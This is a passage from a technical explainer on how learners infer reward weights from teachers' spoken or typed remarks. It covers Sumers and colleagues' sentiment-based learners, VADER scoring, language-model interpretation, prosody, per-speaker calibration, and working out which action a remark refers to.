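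The estimate of 19.7 is impossible, because no object is worth more than 10 points. This does little harm in the game, where the learner only has to rank the hauls correctly, but it shows how much the learner trusts the wording. A variance of 1/2 amounts to assuming that a teacher who writes "excellent" means 17, give or take a point or so, on a scale from −30 to 30. With a variance of 25, the same praise would give estimates of 7.3 for pink squares and 3.6 for blue circles. Sumers and colleagues chose the smaller variance by grid search, trying a range of settings and keeping the one that worked best.

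That trust also affects how much the learner explores. At the start of each level, it draws one set of weights at random from its belief and chooses the haul that would be best if those weights were correct. Uncertain weights vary more from draw to draw, so the learner sometimes tries objects it knows little about. After the praise above, a blue circle is worth more than a pink square in about 7 per cent of draws, while an object of a kind the learner has never collected is worth more in about one in 5,000.

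### Two rules for what teachers leave out

The method so far is what the researchers call the "literal" learner. It handles the bare messages mentioned earlier badly, such as "pink circles", which teachers used to mean that pink circles were good. VADER detects no sentiment in these words and returns 0. The literal learner treats this 0 as a measurement, which is worse than ignoring the message. Its estimate for pink circles stays at 0 while the standard deviation drops from 5 to 0.7, so it becomes almost certain that pink circles are worth nothing.

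The "pragmatic" learner is the same program with two extra rules, both based on conversational conventions that the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975. One convention is that people say no more than they need to. The first rule therefore changes any neutral score to +15, so "pink circles" now counts as praise for pink circles. The downside is that an irrelevant message with no emotional words also counts as praise for something.

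The second rule relies on the convention that people say what is relevant. If a feature mattered, the teacher would probably have mentioned it. So after each update the learner makes another one, with a score of −30, for all the features that the first one did not involve. Sumers and colleagues describe the effect as a gradual decay. If each of the eight unmentioned features enters the second target as a 1, a single remark about blue squares lowers the others from 0 to about −3.7 each. (Scaling that target to add up to 1 would lower them to about −26, which is hardly gradual.)

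The second rule makes most sense after a description. After an evaluation, the features "not mentioned" are those the learner did not collect. If the first message it receives is "Not a good move", the learner lowers its estimates for the objects it took, as it should, but then also lowers its estimates for all the others.

The rule suits a game in which a few kinds of object bring in most of the points, but it would work badly in the household with the cup of tea. A teacher who says "I don't like the rug getting wet" doesn't mention that she wants her tea delivered, because she takes it for granted. A learner with this rule would treat her silence as evidence against delivering it.

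### A network trained on the same remarks

The researchers also tried leaving out the steps. They trained a small neural network to estimate the teacher's nine weights from a message and the feature counts of the learner's haul. The network represents each word as a list of 30 numbers, averages the lists over the message, and passes the average and the counts through one hidden layer.

Learners had mostly played well, so a network trained on all the games would have learned to predict that whatever the learner did was good. The researchers therefore discarded successful games until the good and bad ones balanced, which left 388 episodes from 98 teachers. They then replayed each episode under all 36 codes, swapping the colour and shape words in the message to match, which produced almost 14,000 examples. They always tested the network on teachers and codes that were not in its training data.

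Over several levels, the network's guesses go through the same kind of update as before, with each guess treated as a measurement of one weight. Sumers and colleagues compare training the network to training a cleaning robot in the factory so that it can later adapt to its owner. But the network learned from every teacher's true weights, which the researchers knew because they had assigned them. A robot manufacturer wouldn't know its customers' true weights. The literal and pragmatic learners need labelled remarks and some tuning, but no information about what any teacher really wants.

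### The test with live teachers

For the main test, 148 new people, recruited through another site, Prolific, each taught one of the three programs for ten levels. The score was the percentage of the highest possible score on each level, averaged over the ten levels. The researchers also replayed the remarks from the original games to each program, so the teacher's words responded to what some other learner had done.

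| Learner | Score with replayed remarks | Score with a live teacher | Number of live teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 46 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 47 |
| Network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 55 |
| Human | – | 44.3 | 104 |

The pragmatic learner clearly performed best. In a statistical model covering both the live games and the replays, it beat the literal learner by 7.8 points (95 per cent interval 2.7 to 12.9) and the network by 11.5 (3.7 to 19.4). The literal learner's 3.8-point lead over the network could easily be chance, and the two scored practically the same with live teachers. In the preprint's abstract, Sumers and colleagues reported significant gains over the network for both sentiment-based learners. They were more restrained in the published abstract, writing that the network "approaches the performance" of the literal learner.

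All three programs scored higher with live teachers than in the replays. The statistical model showed no overall difference between the two conditions, but it did show a growing advantage for live teaching over successive levels. A live teacher can see that the learner is still collecting blue circles and tell it to stop. The network gained the most from live teaching, almost ten points, which is a good reason to distrust any evaluation that only replays old remarks.

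The comparison with human learners is the least reliable part of the results. The pragmatic learner came within 1.5 points of them, which the researchers call near-human performance. However, the human learners saw their score after every level, and the programs did not. With ten total scores and nine unknown weights, an attentive person could work out a good deal without reading the feedback. But human learners also had to steer to their objects with arrow keys in eight seconds, while the mathematical version of the task is a choice from a list of 124 hauls. Some human learners ignored their teachers, and they came from a different recruitment site. The human score of 44.3 is a rough indication of what people manage in this game, and a program that matched it would not necessarily understand remarks as well as a person does.

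### Learning from one kind of remark

In a separate test, the researchers drew remarks at random from the whole corpus, along with the haul each one referred to. After each remark, the learner played 100 new levels. They then repeated the test with evaluations only, descriptions only and instructions only. Scores are again percentages of the best possible score, averaged over ten remarks.

| Learner | All remarks | Evaluations only | Descriptions only | Instructions only |
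|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Pragmatic | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.7 |
| Network | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 | – |

Evaluations did surprisingly well. The literal learner learned almost as much from them as from descriptions, and the network learned slightly more. One vague "good job" gives little evidence about which object deserved it, but a learner can infer quite a lot from ten of them about ten different hauls.

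The two extra rules helped most with descriptions, where they added 17.6 points. Sumers and colleagues point out that descriptions matter most at the start of the game, when the learner knows nothing. They report results only for the two rules together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. My guess is that the first accounts for much of the gain, since a literal learner that hears "pink circles" is worse off than one that hears nothing.

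Instructions scored lowest, which is consistent with how crudely the programs fill in the target. In later experiments, instructions were the most useful kind of remark in the short run, so the low score probably reflects this program more than instructions in general.

Every program did better on this mixture of teachers than on the replayed remarks of one teacher at a time, and the network improved enough to overtake the literal learner. Sumers and colleagues suspect that the network is sensitive to the quirks of individual teachers, which average out in a mixture. Most robots would have one owner, so the live scores are the better guide to how such a learner would do at home.

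The network's results gave some support to the method's central idea. Without being told that there are different kinds of remark, the network learned to link praise and criticism to the objects just collected, and to link colour and shape words directly to features whatever the learner had done. Its main failure was with negative descriptions such as "yellow is bad". The preprint attributes this to averaging the words, while the published version notes that such remarks are rare and suggests more data. Both explanations are plausible. If teachers nearly always name a colour because they like it, the network will learn to treat naming a colour as praise.

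### How much depends on the game

The teachers could name every feature in a word or two, and did so predictably enough that a list of synonyms such as "pink", "magenta", "purple" and "violet" could find the features in a description. All the instructions pointed to a corner of the screen. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that linking instructions to actions in more complex settings is an open problem. Linking descriptions to features would be just as hard in a kitchen, where a teacher may object to something that the list doesn't include.

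The game's reward also suited the method. An object's colour and shape determined its value to within a few points, so a weighted sum of features was almost certain to fit well. The game had no exceptions like the rug that is off limits only when the cup is full.

Each remark followed a finished attempt, so the learner also never had to decide which moment of its behaviour the teacher meant. Three of the constants (the multiplier of 30, the variance of 1/2 and the −30) came from a search for values that worked in this game. The live test used new people but the same game, so there is no evidence that these constants would work in another one.

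### What later work has kept and replaced

In their 2022 mushroom study, Sumers and colleagues kept the weighted sum of features but changed nearly everything else. Speakers picked their statements from menus, so the study didn't need to score tone or rely on a classifier that could make mistakes. A model of the speaker replaced the hand-set rules. In this model, the speaker tends to choose whichever statement would earn her listener the most reward, and the listener infers her weights from her choice. A feature she leaves out then counts for less only to the extent that a helpful speaker would have mentioned it. This inference is much better founded than a fixed −30.

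The researchers tested this on 2,772 statements from 99 people. A listener that took each statement literally earned an average reward of 0.79 on later choices. The best listener also inferred whether the speaker was thinking of one choice or several, and earned 0.94. Two others, which made a fixed assumption about this, earned 0.83 and 0.91. The gains came mostly on instructions, which a literal listener can only carry out or fail to carry out. However, the study did not let people speak freely, and the original method was designed to learn from free speech.

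Language models now do most of the interpretation. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, lists the 2021 method alongside later systems such as Eureka, which trained a robot hand to spin a pen by repeatedly updating a reward function. The car system described earlier is the 2021 method's closest descendant. It replaces the classifier, VADER and the synonym lists with a language model, whose confidence in each interpretation affects the update, whereas the 2021 learner weighted every remark equally.

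*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) drops the regression. The reward is still a weighted sum of features such as a car's speed or its distance from the middle of the road. A user states a goal, and a language model proposes a list of weights, receives statistics on how the trained agent behaves, and revises the list over five rounds. Unlike the 2021 calculation, this method doesn't give a standard deviation for each weight to show how uncertain the learner still is.

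The end-to-end approach also has a descendant, *Masked IRL* (2025), which ran into a similar problem. It deals with a robot arm that carries a mug, and with simulated people who care about up to five features, such as the mug's distance from a laptop. In its experiments, simply feeding the person's words into the reward model was not enough, because the model easily picked up accidental patterns, much as the 2021 network learned to treat naming a colour as praise. *Masked IRL* therefore uses a language model to mark the irrelevant parts of the robot's state, and trains the reward model to ignore them.

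Researchers have also used regression on features to train language models. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) starts from a rubric of 329 behaviours, scores a model's answers on them, and fits weights so that the weighted sum predicts how the answers rank. Using rankings avoids having to decide how many points "excellent" is worth. But the rankings came from AI feedback, and in these experiments the model under training both scored and ranked the answers, so the fitting involved no human teacher. Many of the 329 behaviours also hardly ever occurred in the settings tested, and feedback gives very little information about the weight of a feature that never appears. The worked example shows the same limit on a smaller scale.

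Other researchers question whether one list of weights can describe a person. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats both the relevant qualities and their weights as dependent on the case, so politeness might decide between one pair of answers and be irrelevant to the next. This probably describes conversation better than a fixed w, but it is much harder to learn from a few remarks, because what a teacher says about one answer may not apply to another.

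The most radical change is to drop the score and train the model directly on the words, as *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) does. It argues that turning verbal feedback into numbers can be unclear or arbitrary, and that praise is much easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a hard programming task, which distorts learning when a model trains on both. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for training on words, because language can convey information beyond the reward, and in some settings learning from language is strictly easier than learning from rewards. The 2021 method already used some of this extra information, since "The light-blue squares are high valued" taught its learner more than a number alone could. But it reduced each remark to a score and a list of features,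 so it lost anything in the teacher's words that fitted neither.

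## Turning words and tone of voice into a score

Every estimate in the 2021 method depends on VADER's score for the remark. A designer who wants a better score can use a list of rated words like VADER's, train a classifier on labelled remarks, or give a language model the remark along with a record of what the learner did. These options differ in the resources they need and in how much of the situation they take into account. When the teacher speaks instead of typing, her tone of voice provides further evidence. The same score can also mean different things for remarks by different people.

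### Adding up rated words

VADER (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) consists of a lexicon, which is a list of words with a rating for each, and a few rules. To build the lexicon, Hutto and Gilbert had ten online workers rate each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 to +4, without seeing them in a sentence. They then dropped the items with an average rating of zero and those on which the raters disagreed widely, which left about 7,500. "Okay" has a rating of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

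The paper explains the rules in general terms, and the exact arithmetic is in the program itself. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the version that comes with a popular Python library. Leaving out a few special cases, it works like this:

1. Each word gets its rating from the lexicon. Unlisted words get 0.
2. If one of the three words before a rated word is a negation such as "not" or "don't", the program multiplies the rating by −0.74. An intensifier such as "very" strengthens the rating by up to 0.293.
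3. If the remark contains "but", the program halves the ratings before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.
4. The program adds up the ratings to get x. Each exclamation mark, up to four, pushes x a further 0.292 away from zero.
5. The score is x/√(x²+15).

The last step scales the sum to between −1 and 1. It divides small sums by about four, while the scores for large sums level off near −1 or 1. "Great" has a sum of 3.1 and scores 3.1/√(3.1² + 15), or 0.62, but a remark with twice that sum scores only 0.85.

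Here are the scores for some things a teacher might say to the tea robot, assuming that the lexicon lists none of the other words:

| Remark | Rated word | x | Score | What the teacher means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | great | 3.10 | +0.62 | praise |
| "not a good move" | good, flipped | −1.41 | −0.34 | complaint |
| "not like that" | like, flipped | −1.11 | −0.28 | complaint |
| "did you have to do it like that?" | like | 1.50 | +0.36 | complaint |
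| "I don't think that was a good idea" | good | 1.90 | +0.44 | complaint |
| "great, but the rug is wet" | great, halved | 1.55 | +0.37 | mostly complaint |
| "you put the red cup there again" | none | 0 | 0 | complaint |
| "what a horrible day" | horrible | −2.50 | −0.54 | nothing about the robot |

The second row matches the −10 in the last section, since the 2021 learner multiplied VADER's scores by 30. The third row is right by luck, because VADER treats "like" as a word of affection. *example of nltk s vader scoring text*, which Laurie posted to a programmers' forum, shows the word with a rating of +1.5. In "not like that", "like that" only means "in that manner", but "not" flips the rating, making the score negative. Without "not", the same misreading makes VADER score a complaint as praise.

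This scoring is fragile enough that two versions of the same program give the common complaint "no, not like that" opposite signs. In the Python version, "no" doesn't count as a negation and has a negative rating of its own, so the remark scores lower than "not like that". *R/vader_sentiment_word.R*, part of a version for the statistics language R, has a special rule for "no". The rule cancels the word's own rating and flips the rating of "like" to −1.11, and "not" then flips it back to +0.82. Worked out by hand, the final score is +0.21.

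Hutto and Gilbert report that looking three words back catches nearly 90 per cent of the cases in which a negation reverses the meaning. This misses "I don't think that was a good idea", because "don't" is four words before "good" even though the program skips one-letter words. Reversing the score can also overcorrect. In GitHub's *Incorrect results for sentences containing negations* (2019), a user reports that "Not the worst show I've seen" scores +0.51, higher than "good" on its own.

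In its designers' own test on 4,200 tweets, VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.881 with the average of 20 human raters, compared with 0.888 for a single rater. It also sorted the tweets into positive, negative and neutral more accurately than single raters did. But the ratings measured how positive a tweet sounded to strangers, since the writers did not rate their own tweets. A word list is also less suited to a teacher's remarks than to a collection of tweets. *A Comparison of Lexicon-Based and ML-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2023) points out that such tools are unreliable on short texts, though the errors may not matter over a large amount of text if they are independent. A teacher makes few remarks, and the errors in scoring them are not independent, because she repeats favourite phrases such as "like that" and the same mistake recurs each time.

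A word list still has advantages. It is fast and needs no training data, and a designer can see why a remark got its score and change the entry. For the tea robot, deleting "like" from the list would correct one row of the table and change the score for "not like that" to zero.

An older system used word scores chosen by its designers. Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda (2010) trained a robot by voice with a vocabulary of 250 words, in which "excellent" was worth +50 and "terrible" −50, according to *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*. The teacher spoke while the robot was working, and the learning algorithm used the scores as extra reward, so their size matters. If the task gives 10 points for delivering a cup, one "excellent" is worth five deliveries. In the regression of the last section, by contrast, the scores only had to be in proportion to one another.

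### Feeling and judgement

Better arithmetic would not fix the last two rows of the table, because some remarks with negative wording don't judge the learner, and some judgments of the learner contain no negative wording.

A teacher who says "what a horrible day" while the robot is setting down her tea may be upset about a phone call. But the phrase scores −0.54, lower than "not a good move", and a learner that uses this score as feedback will treat the remark as a sign that she disliked something about the delivery. In the shape-collecting game, teachers had little to be upset about besides the game itself, but at home people complain about the weather and the neighbours within earshot of the robot all day.

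A word-based score can also make the opposite mistake and miss a complaint. "You put the red cup there again" contains no negative word, and only someone who knows that she moved the cup back yesterday would hear the complaint in "again". VADER scores the sentence 0, which would make the literal learner of the last section more certain that red cups don't matter. The pragmatic learner would count the sentence as praise, because its default for neutral remarks is +15.

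*AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of short stories that convey emotions through situations without naming them, offers some evidence of how often this happens. VADER's median score had the wrong sign for six of the eight emotions. Stories of amazement scored −0.45 and stories of admiration −0.19, while rage, grief and loathing scored close to neutral, between +0.04 and +0.07. Much of the score came from ordinary words such as "hand", "block", "clean" and "like". A teacher's remarks are usually blunter than these stories, but VADER would mis-score "the rug was clean this morning" for the same reason.

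Sentiment can still be useful for a smaller job. *Learning from Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening et al., 2016) uses it to sort people's explanations into advice about what to do and warnings about what to avoid. The score only determines whether the sentence means "do" or "don't", and the rest of the sentence supplies the action, so the difference between a −10 and a −16 matters much less. The sorting can also be wrong. "It would be great if you kept off the rug" is a positively worded warning, and a simple filter would treat it as advice to go on the rug.

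### Training a classifier

A designer can avoid writing rules by collecting remarks, having people label them as praise or complaint, and training a classifier to learn which words and phrases go with each label. The labels can record whether the teacher approved of the run, which is what the designer needs to know. Given enough examples, the classifier could learn that "again" at the end of a remark to a robot usually signals disapproval.

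It is difficult to get training examples from the right setting. Hutto and Gilbert trained several standard classifiers on one kind of text and tested them on others, using tweets, film reviews, product reviews and newspaper opinion pieces. In three of the four settings, VADER matched or beat classifiers trained on the same kind of text. In 2014 they put the best accuracy for classifying single sentences as positive or negative at around 80 per cent. The sentiment software in Krening's critique agent was trained on film reviews, which use different language from people talking to a robot in a radiation leak.

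The teacher in the Policy Shaping example is right 80 per cent of the time. If a classifier that is 80 per cent accurate interpreted that teacher's words, the learner would receive the right judgement only 68 per cent of the time. The learner would then need four approvals to be about as sure of an action as it would be after two key presses.

A word list can be fitted to one subject without the thousands of labels that some classifiers need. *CIDER* (2023) learns how positive or negative each word is from unlabelled texts on that subject. On sets of posts about the weather, it was significantly more accurate than VADER with its standard list. A manufacturer could do the same with recordings of people talking to household robots, where "wet" is much more likely to be a complaint than elsewhere.

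Small trained models are still competitive. *Commander-GPT* (2025), a study of sarcasm in posts that combine text with pictures, found that small models trained on the task, such as the 2018 language model BERT, did better than large general ones. They are also small enough to run on the robot.

### Giving a language model the whole situation

A designer can give a language model the remark along with the task, a description of the run and the teacher's earlier remarks, then ask whether the remark is about the learner's behaviour, how strongly the teacher approves or disapproves, and how sure the model is. If the run's log shows that the robot has put the red cup on the shelf three times and the teacher has moved it twice, "you put the red cup there again" is easy to read as criticism. If the log shows that nothing has gone wrong, "what a horrible day" is more likely to be about the day.

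Sarcasm is the best-measured part of this ability. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) ranks models on how well they label posts, with a separate set of hard sarcastic ones. The 15 best models recognised between 94 and 100 per cent of these. This recall score ignores false alarms, so a model that labelled every post sarcastic would score 100. But the same models had an F1 score of at least 0.959 on the ordinary posts, so they were not simply guessing "sarcastic". Most of them are small or cheap, and the most expensive costs about five dollars for 50,000 posts.

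*Commander-GPT*, by contrast, reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 often do poorly on sarcasm, sometimes little better than chance. Part of the difference is that these models are older than most of those in the ranking. The rest is probably that *Commander-GPT* deals with posts whose sarcasm may depend on a picture. Remarks to a robot can similarly depend on the scene, because "lovely" after a spill on the rug is recognizable as sarcasm only to someone who knows about the spill. The high scores on text alone are therefore probably too optimistic for a robot whose model gets a poor description of the scene.

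*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, concludes that making models larger does not guarantee that they understand what speakers imply, especially through sarcasm that depends on culture or context. It also reports that systems detect sarcasm less well in varieties such as Indian English than in varieties such as British English. A teacher's background could thus affect how often the robot misinterprets her.

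None of these figures cover negation or indirect criticism. A current model probably understands "not like that", but a high score on sarcasm is weak evidence that it can recognize a flat complaint such as "you put the red cup there again". Sarcasm is often recognizable by its exaggeration, which this remark lacks. A designer who cares about such remarks has to collect examples and test the model on them.

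Giving the model the run can also bias its score. Suppose the robot spills tea and the teacher says "oh well". The model may return a strongly negative score because spills are usually bad, even though she said it because she doesn't mind. The learner would then mistake the model's opinion of spills for the teacher's. Bayes' rule instead compares the probability that she would say this if she minded with the probability that she would say it if she didn't. As a precaution, the model can also score the run without the remark. If the score is the same with and without "oh well", it came from the run alone.

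VADER can't make this mistake, because its input doesn't include the run. This is a reason to use both methods. When the word list and the language model give a remark different signs, the learner can make a smaller update or ask for clarification.

### Loudness, pitch and energy

Spoken remarks also have prosody, the tune and force of the voice. The same "no" can be a mild correction or a shout. Kim and Scassellati (2007), in *Learning to Refine Behavior Using Prosodic Feedback*, taught a robot to wave using only prosody. As *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* describes the system, it cut the tutor's speech into 25-millisecond snippets and measured the total energy of each, along with two variances calculated from the sound's spectrum, which describes how its energy is spread over low and high frequencies. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm used these measurements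 to look for the wave that the tutor liked best. Waving is a simple task, and the robot did not have to work out which of several features the tutor meant.

In the study that used only "yes" and "no", Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) also examined how much tone reveals about the quality of an action. Twenty-eight people worked in pairs. One person in each pair was the teacher. The other secretly controlled the robot with arrow keys, guided only by the teacher's voice and unable to see the acorn, the squirrel or the bombs. The robot took a step every 1.25 seconds. The researchers told the teachers to speak as they would to a two-year-old, so their tone was probably livelier than it would be in a kitchen.

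They measured the length, repetition, pitch, energy and loudness of every "yes" and "no", and compared these with the advantage of the robot's move. Advantage is how much better an action is than what the learner would ordinarily do in that state. Here they compared each move with perfect play instead, so the best move had an advantage of 0 and all others had negative advantages.

Tone was a good cue for distinguishing "yes" from "no". Thirteen of the 14 teachers said the two words with significantly different loudness and energy, and teachers generally put more force into "no". Pitch differed for seven. These differences would help a learner that catches only a grunt or a muffled word, though designers who expect enthusiasm to be loud may be surprised that "no" was the more forceful word.

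Tone was much worse at indicating how good or bad a move was. Loudness and energy correlated significantly with advantage for only three teachers, and the coefficients were small, at most about 0.25. One was negative, so that person spoke more forcefully when the feedback was wrong. Across the whole group, neither loudness and energy nor pitch correlated significantly with advantage. Length and repetition had no significant correlation at all. Even the small correlations may be inflated, because the researchers gave the measurements for "no" a minus sign before comparing them with advantage, so some of the agreement could come from the word alone.

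They then trained a TAMER learner on recordings of four sessions, once with only the words and once with the tone as well, and counted the states in which each version preferred the best move. Adding tone helped significantly for three of the four teachers, but not for the group as a whole. The researchers call the results preliminary, which is fair because they had only four teachers and chose those sessions for their complete data.

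In a second study, one person played three Atari games for ten minutes each and said "yes" and "no" about the play. Pitch correlated with reward in two of the games. In Space Invaders the correlation was 0.37 for "yes" and −0.38 for "no", meaning that the player's voice tended to be higher on "yes" when the reward was larger and on "no" when it was smaller. In Seaquest the correlations were 0.20 and −0.77, and in Ms. Pac-Man neither was significant.

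The researchers used this to train a reward model. Their method pushes the model to give similar rewards to two stretches of play if the player said the same word in both at a similar pitch. Average scores rose from 414 to 663 in Ms. Pac-Man, from 679 to 704 in Seaquest and from 1,235 to 1,781 in Space Invaders. The baseline used neither the words nor the tone, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from tone. The scores were also the best of three training runs. The player was commenting on their own play and may sound different when judging someone else's.

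Given this evidence, the safest approach is to use the words to decide whether a remark scores as positive or negative, and the tone to adjust the size of the score a little. Sarcasm is the exception, because going by the words alone would score a flat "great" after a spill as praise.

### Signals nobody has explained

All of these methods assume the designer knows what the signals generally mean. But some teachers use their own signals, such as a click of the tongue, or speak a language the software doesn't support. In that case, the learner can try to infer what the signals mean while it learns the task.

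In *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions*, Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013) gave a robot a list of possible tasks and a list of possible meanings for the teacher's signals. The robot looked for the combination of task and meanings that best fit everything the teacher had signalled.

An example shows why this can work, and how it can get stuck. Suppose the teacher speaks Polish and the robot doesn't. She wants her tea either on the table or on the sideboard, and of the words "tak" and "nie", one is praise and the other is criticism. She uses the right word 90 per cent of the time. The robot moves towards the table and she says "tak", it moves towards the sideboard and she says "nie", and it moves towards the table again and she says "tak". Two explanations now have a probability of 50 per cent each. She may want the table and use "tak" as praise, or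 she may want the sideboard and use "tak" as criticism. More steps in these two directions will never show which explanation is right.

It helps to take an action that would be wrong in either case. If the robot carries the tea back to the kitchen and she says "nie", then "nie" is probably criticism, and the probability that she wants the tea on the table rises to about 90 per cent. A learner that doesn't know what the signals mean should therefore take a clearly bad or clearly good action early on.

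In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) start with a robot that can already evaluate its actions, using either a built-in reward or a teacher's "correct" and "wrong", but must learn what the teacher's gestures mean. When the teacher makes a gesture, the robot tries an action and compares the outcome with its prediction. If the outcome is better than predicted, the robot strengthens the link between the gesture and that action. It can then use the link as advice when it sees the same gesture in a different place, and each place where the teacher makes the gesture helps it learn the meaning.

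They tested the system on simulated sorting and maze tasks and on a real robot, and report that it learned faster and needed fewer signals from the teacher, without being told what the gestures meant. The robot did know that the gestures were instructions, and it had a fixed set of signals to choose from. Free speech is harder because the robot would first have to decide which sounds are signals. Now that language models are available, this kind of learning matters less for words, which have public meanings, and more for tone, gestures and private habits.

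### Calibrating to one speaker

People use even familiar words differently. Hutto and Gilbert improved agreement among their raters by telling them to choose the score that "most other people" would give, so their lexicon describes an average speaker rather than any particular teacher. "Okay" scores +0.23, but it may be a complaint when it comes from someone who says "wonderful" about everything.

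Correcting each remark's score by subtracting the teacher's average works badly when the learner is doing well. If she praises nine runs out of ten because they were good, the correction makes that deserved praise look almost neutral.

The regression in the last section could include her habits. Suppose she adds a constant a to every score because she is generous, and stretches her scores by a factor b because she is excitable. Her scores would then be centred on a + b(f·w) instead of f·w. But the entries of f add up to 1, so adding a to the score is the same as adding a to every weight, and we can't tell from the remarks alone whether she is generous or likes everything.

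Adding a constant to every score can change what the learner does. If pink squares are worth 4 points to the teacher and blue circles −2, and she adds 5 to both, the learner will estimate 9 and 3. It will rank the two correctly but still collect circles, which she dislikes. Scaling all the weights by the factor b doesn't change the learner's choices, but b becomes important when the learner adds the remarks of two teachers together or mixes them with some other reward.

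To separate her habits from her wishes, the learner needs runs whose worth it knows by other means. One way is to show the teacher a few recordings before she starts, have her comment on each in her own words, and then ask her to rate it, with 0 meaning no better than doing nothing. Say her ratings are −5, 0 and +5, and her comments score 0, 7 and 14 on the scale from −30 to 30. Then a is 7 and b is 1.4. To convert a later remark to a rating, the learner subtracts 7 from its score and divides by 1.4. "Okay" scores 6.8, so from her it means about −0.1, or no opinion. Three recordings are enough to calculate a and b, but too few to rely on. With ten or so, the scatter around the line also gives an estimate of how erratic her comments are, which the learner can use in place of a fixed variance.

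The learner can adjust its ratings of single words in the same way. It might treat the lexicon's 0.9 for "okay" as the average of five earlier observations. If she then says "okay" about ten runs that she rates at −1 on average on the lexicon's scale, her own value for the word is (5 × 0.9 − 10 × 1)/15, or about −0.4. Words she hasn't used yet keep their usual ratings. For a language model, the equivalent is to include some of her past remarks and ratings in the prompt as examples.

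Tone needs calibration even more than words do, because microphones and voices differ so much. Knierim, Jain and colleagues had each teacher read a short paragraph aloud before the session, which took about 30 seconds. They then expressed the tone of each remark as a distance from that person's normal voice:

z = (measurement − her average) / her standard deviation

Say a quiet teacher has an average loudness of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and a loud teacher has an average of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the quiet teacher says "no" at 0.035, z is 3. If the loud teacher says "no" at 0.07, z is 0.5, even though her "no" is twice as loud.

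Multiplying z by the score for the word can turn criticism into praise. A "no" spoken more softly than usual has a negative z, and multiplying it by the −1 for "no" gives a positive number. The designer can avoid this by turning z into a multiplier that is always above zero, such as 2 to the power of z, with a cap for shouting. The learner should also update the average from the teacher's remarks as she teaches, because reading a paragraph aloud is a poor guide to how someone sounds when a robot is about to knock over a vase. The researchers suggest calibration sessions for each teacher, or a system that adapts while she is teaching. Adapting seems necessary in any case, since people get tired, and a bored "yes" in the twentieth minute may mean as much as an enthusiastic one in the first.

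## Deciding which actions and features a remark is about

Even a well-calibrated score is of little use until the learner knows what it applies to. "Not a good move" may refer to a single step or a whole attempt, and in either case the learner was probably doing several things at once. It has to work out which stretch of its behaviour the remark is about and which features of that stretch the teacher liked or disliked.

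### One remark, four possible targets

Suppose the tea robot takes the straight route in four steps:

1. It walks on the rug.
2. It walks on the rug, close to the vase.
3. It turns sharply on the rug, still close to the vase, and spills some tea.
4. It puts the cup on the table.

It then starts back to the kitchen by the same route, and the teacher says "not a good move". She might mean its last action, the whole trip, the sharp turn, or the walk back, which is about to take it past the vase again.

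The table gives the weights the learner would arrive at in each case. The calculation follows the one for a first remark in the shape-collecting game, with the same constants and a score of −10. The last column shows whether the learner would then choose the straight route or the longer left-hand one.

| Assumed target | Vase | Rug | Spill | Delivery | Route next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| putting the cup down | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9.8 | no preference |
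| the whole trip | −8.8 | −13.1 | −4.4 | −4.4 | straight |
| the sharp turn | −9.4 | −9.4 | −9.4 | 0 | left-hand |
| the walk back | −9.6 | −9.6 | 0 | 0 | no preference |
| *Her actual weights* | −4 | 0 | −6 | +10 | left-hand |

Blaming the last action is the most harmful reading, because the learner infers that she dislikes having her tea delivered. If the learner blames the whole trip, the rug gets most of the blame because the robot spent three steps on it. The better route has five steps on the rug, so the robot repeats the route she has just criticised. Only the third reading leads to the right route, and even then the learner infers that she minds the rug as much as the spill.

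The 2021 learner always applied an evaluation to the whole attempt, which is a poor default for a robot that someone watches for hours.

### Timing, tense and pointing words

TAMER's delay rule gives most of the credit to what the learner did about half a second before a key press. With speech, the learner also has to allow for its own processing time. QuickLAP, a system by Abi Nader and colleagues, takes about a second to record a remark, one or two seconds to transcribe it, and up to 1.5 seconds for each of two calls to a language model. They expect faster software to cut this to under a second. Until then, a robot that acts every half second will take 6 to 12 more steps in the three to six seconds before it has an interpretation. It should therefore record when the teacher began to speak and look up in its log what it was doing then.

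The same word can also apply to different moments. Najar and Chetouani separate guidance, which is about future actions, from feedback, which is about past ones, and note that the meaning of both depends partly on the learner's state. If the teacher says "left" before the robot reaches the vase, the word applies to the robot's present position. If she says it after the robot has knocked the vase over, it is a correction, and the robot has to apply it to the position where it turned rather than turn left now.

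Her wording often shows which she means:

| Remark | Likely target | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| "that was too close" | an earlier moment, near the vase | past tense, and only the vase was close |
| "you're going too fast" | what the robot is doing now | present tense |
| "careful!" | the next action | people warn about what has not happened yet |
| "you should have gone round" | the whole route | the alternative replaces all of it |
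| "I didn't like that turn" | the turn, however long ago | names the event |
| "no!" | unclear | timing alone |

None of these clues is certain. "You don't walk that close to a vase" is in the present tense and states a rule, but it is probably a complaint about something the robot has just done. The word "that" usually refers to whatever the teacher noticed most, and people are more likely to notice a spill than a step onto bare floor.

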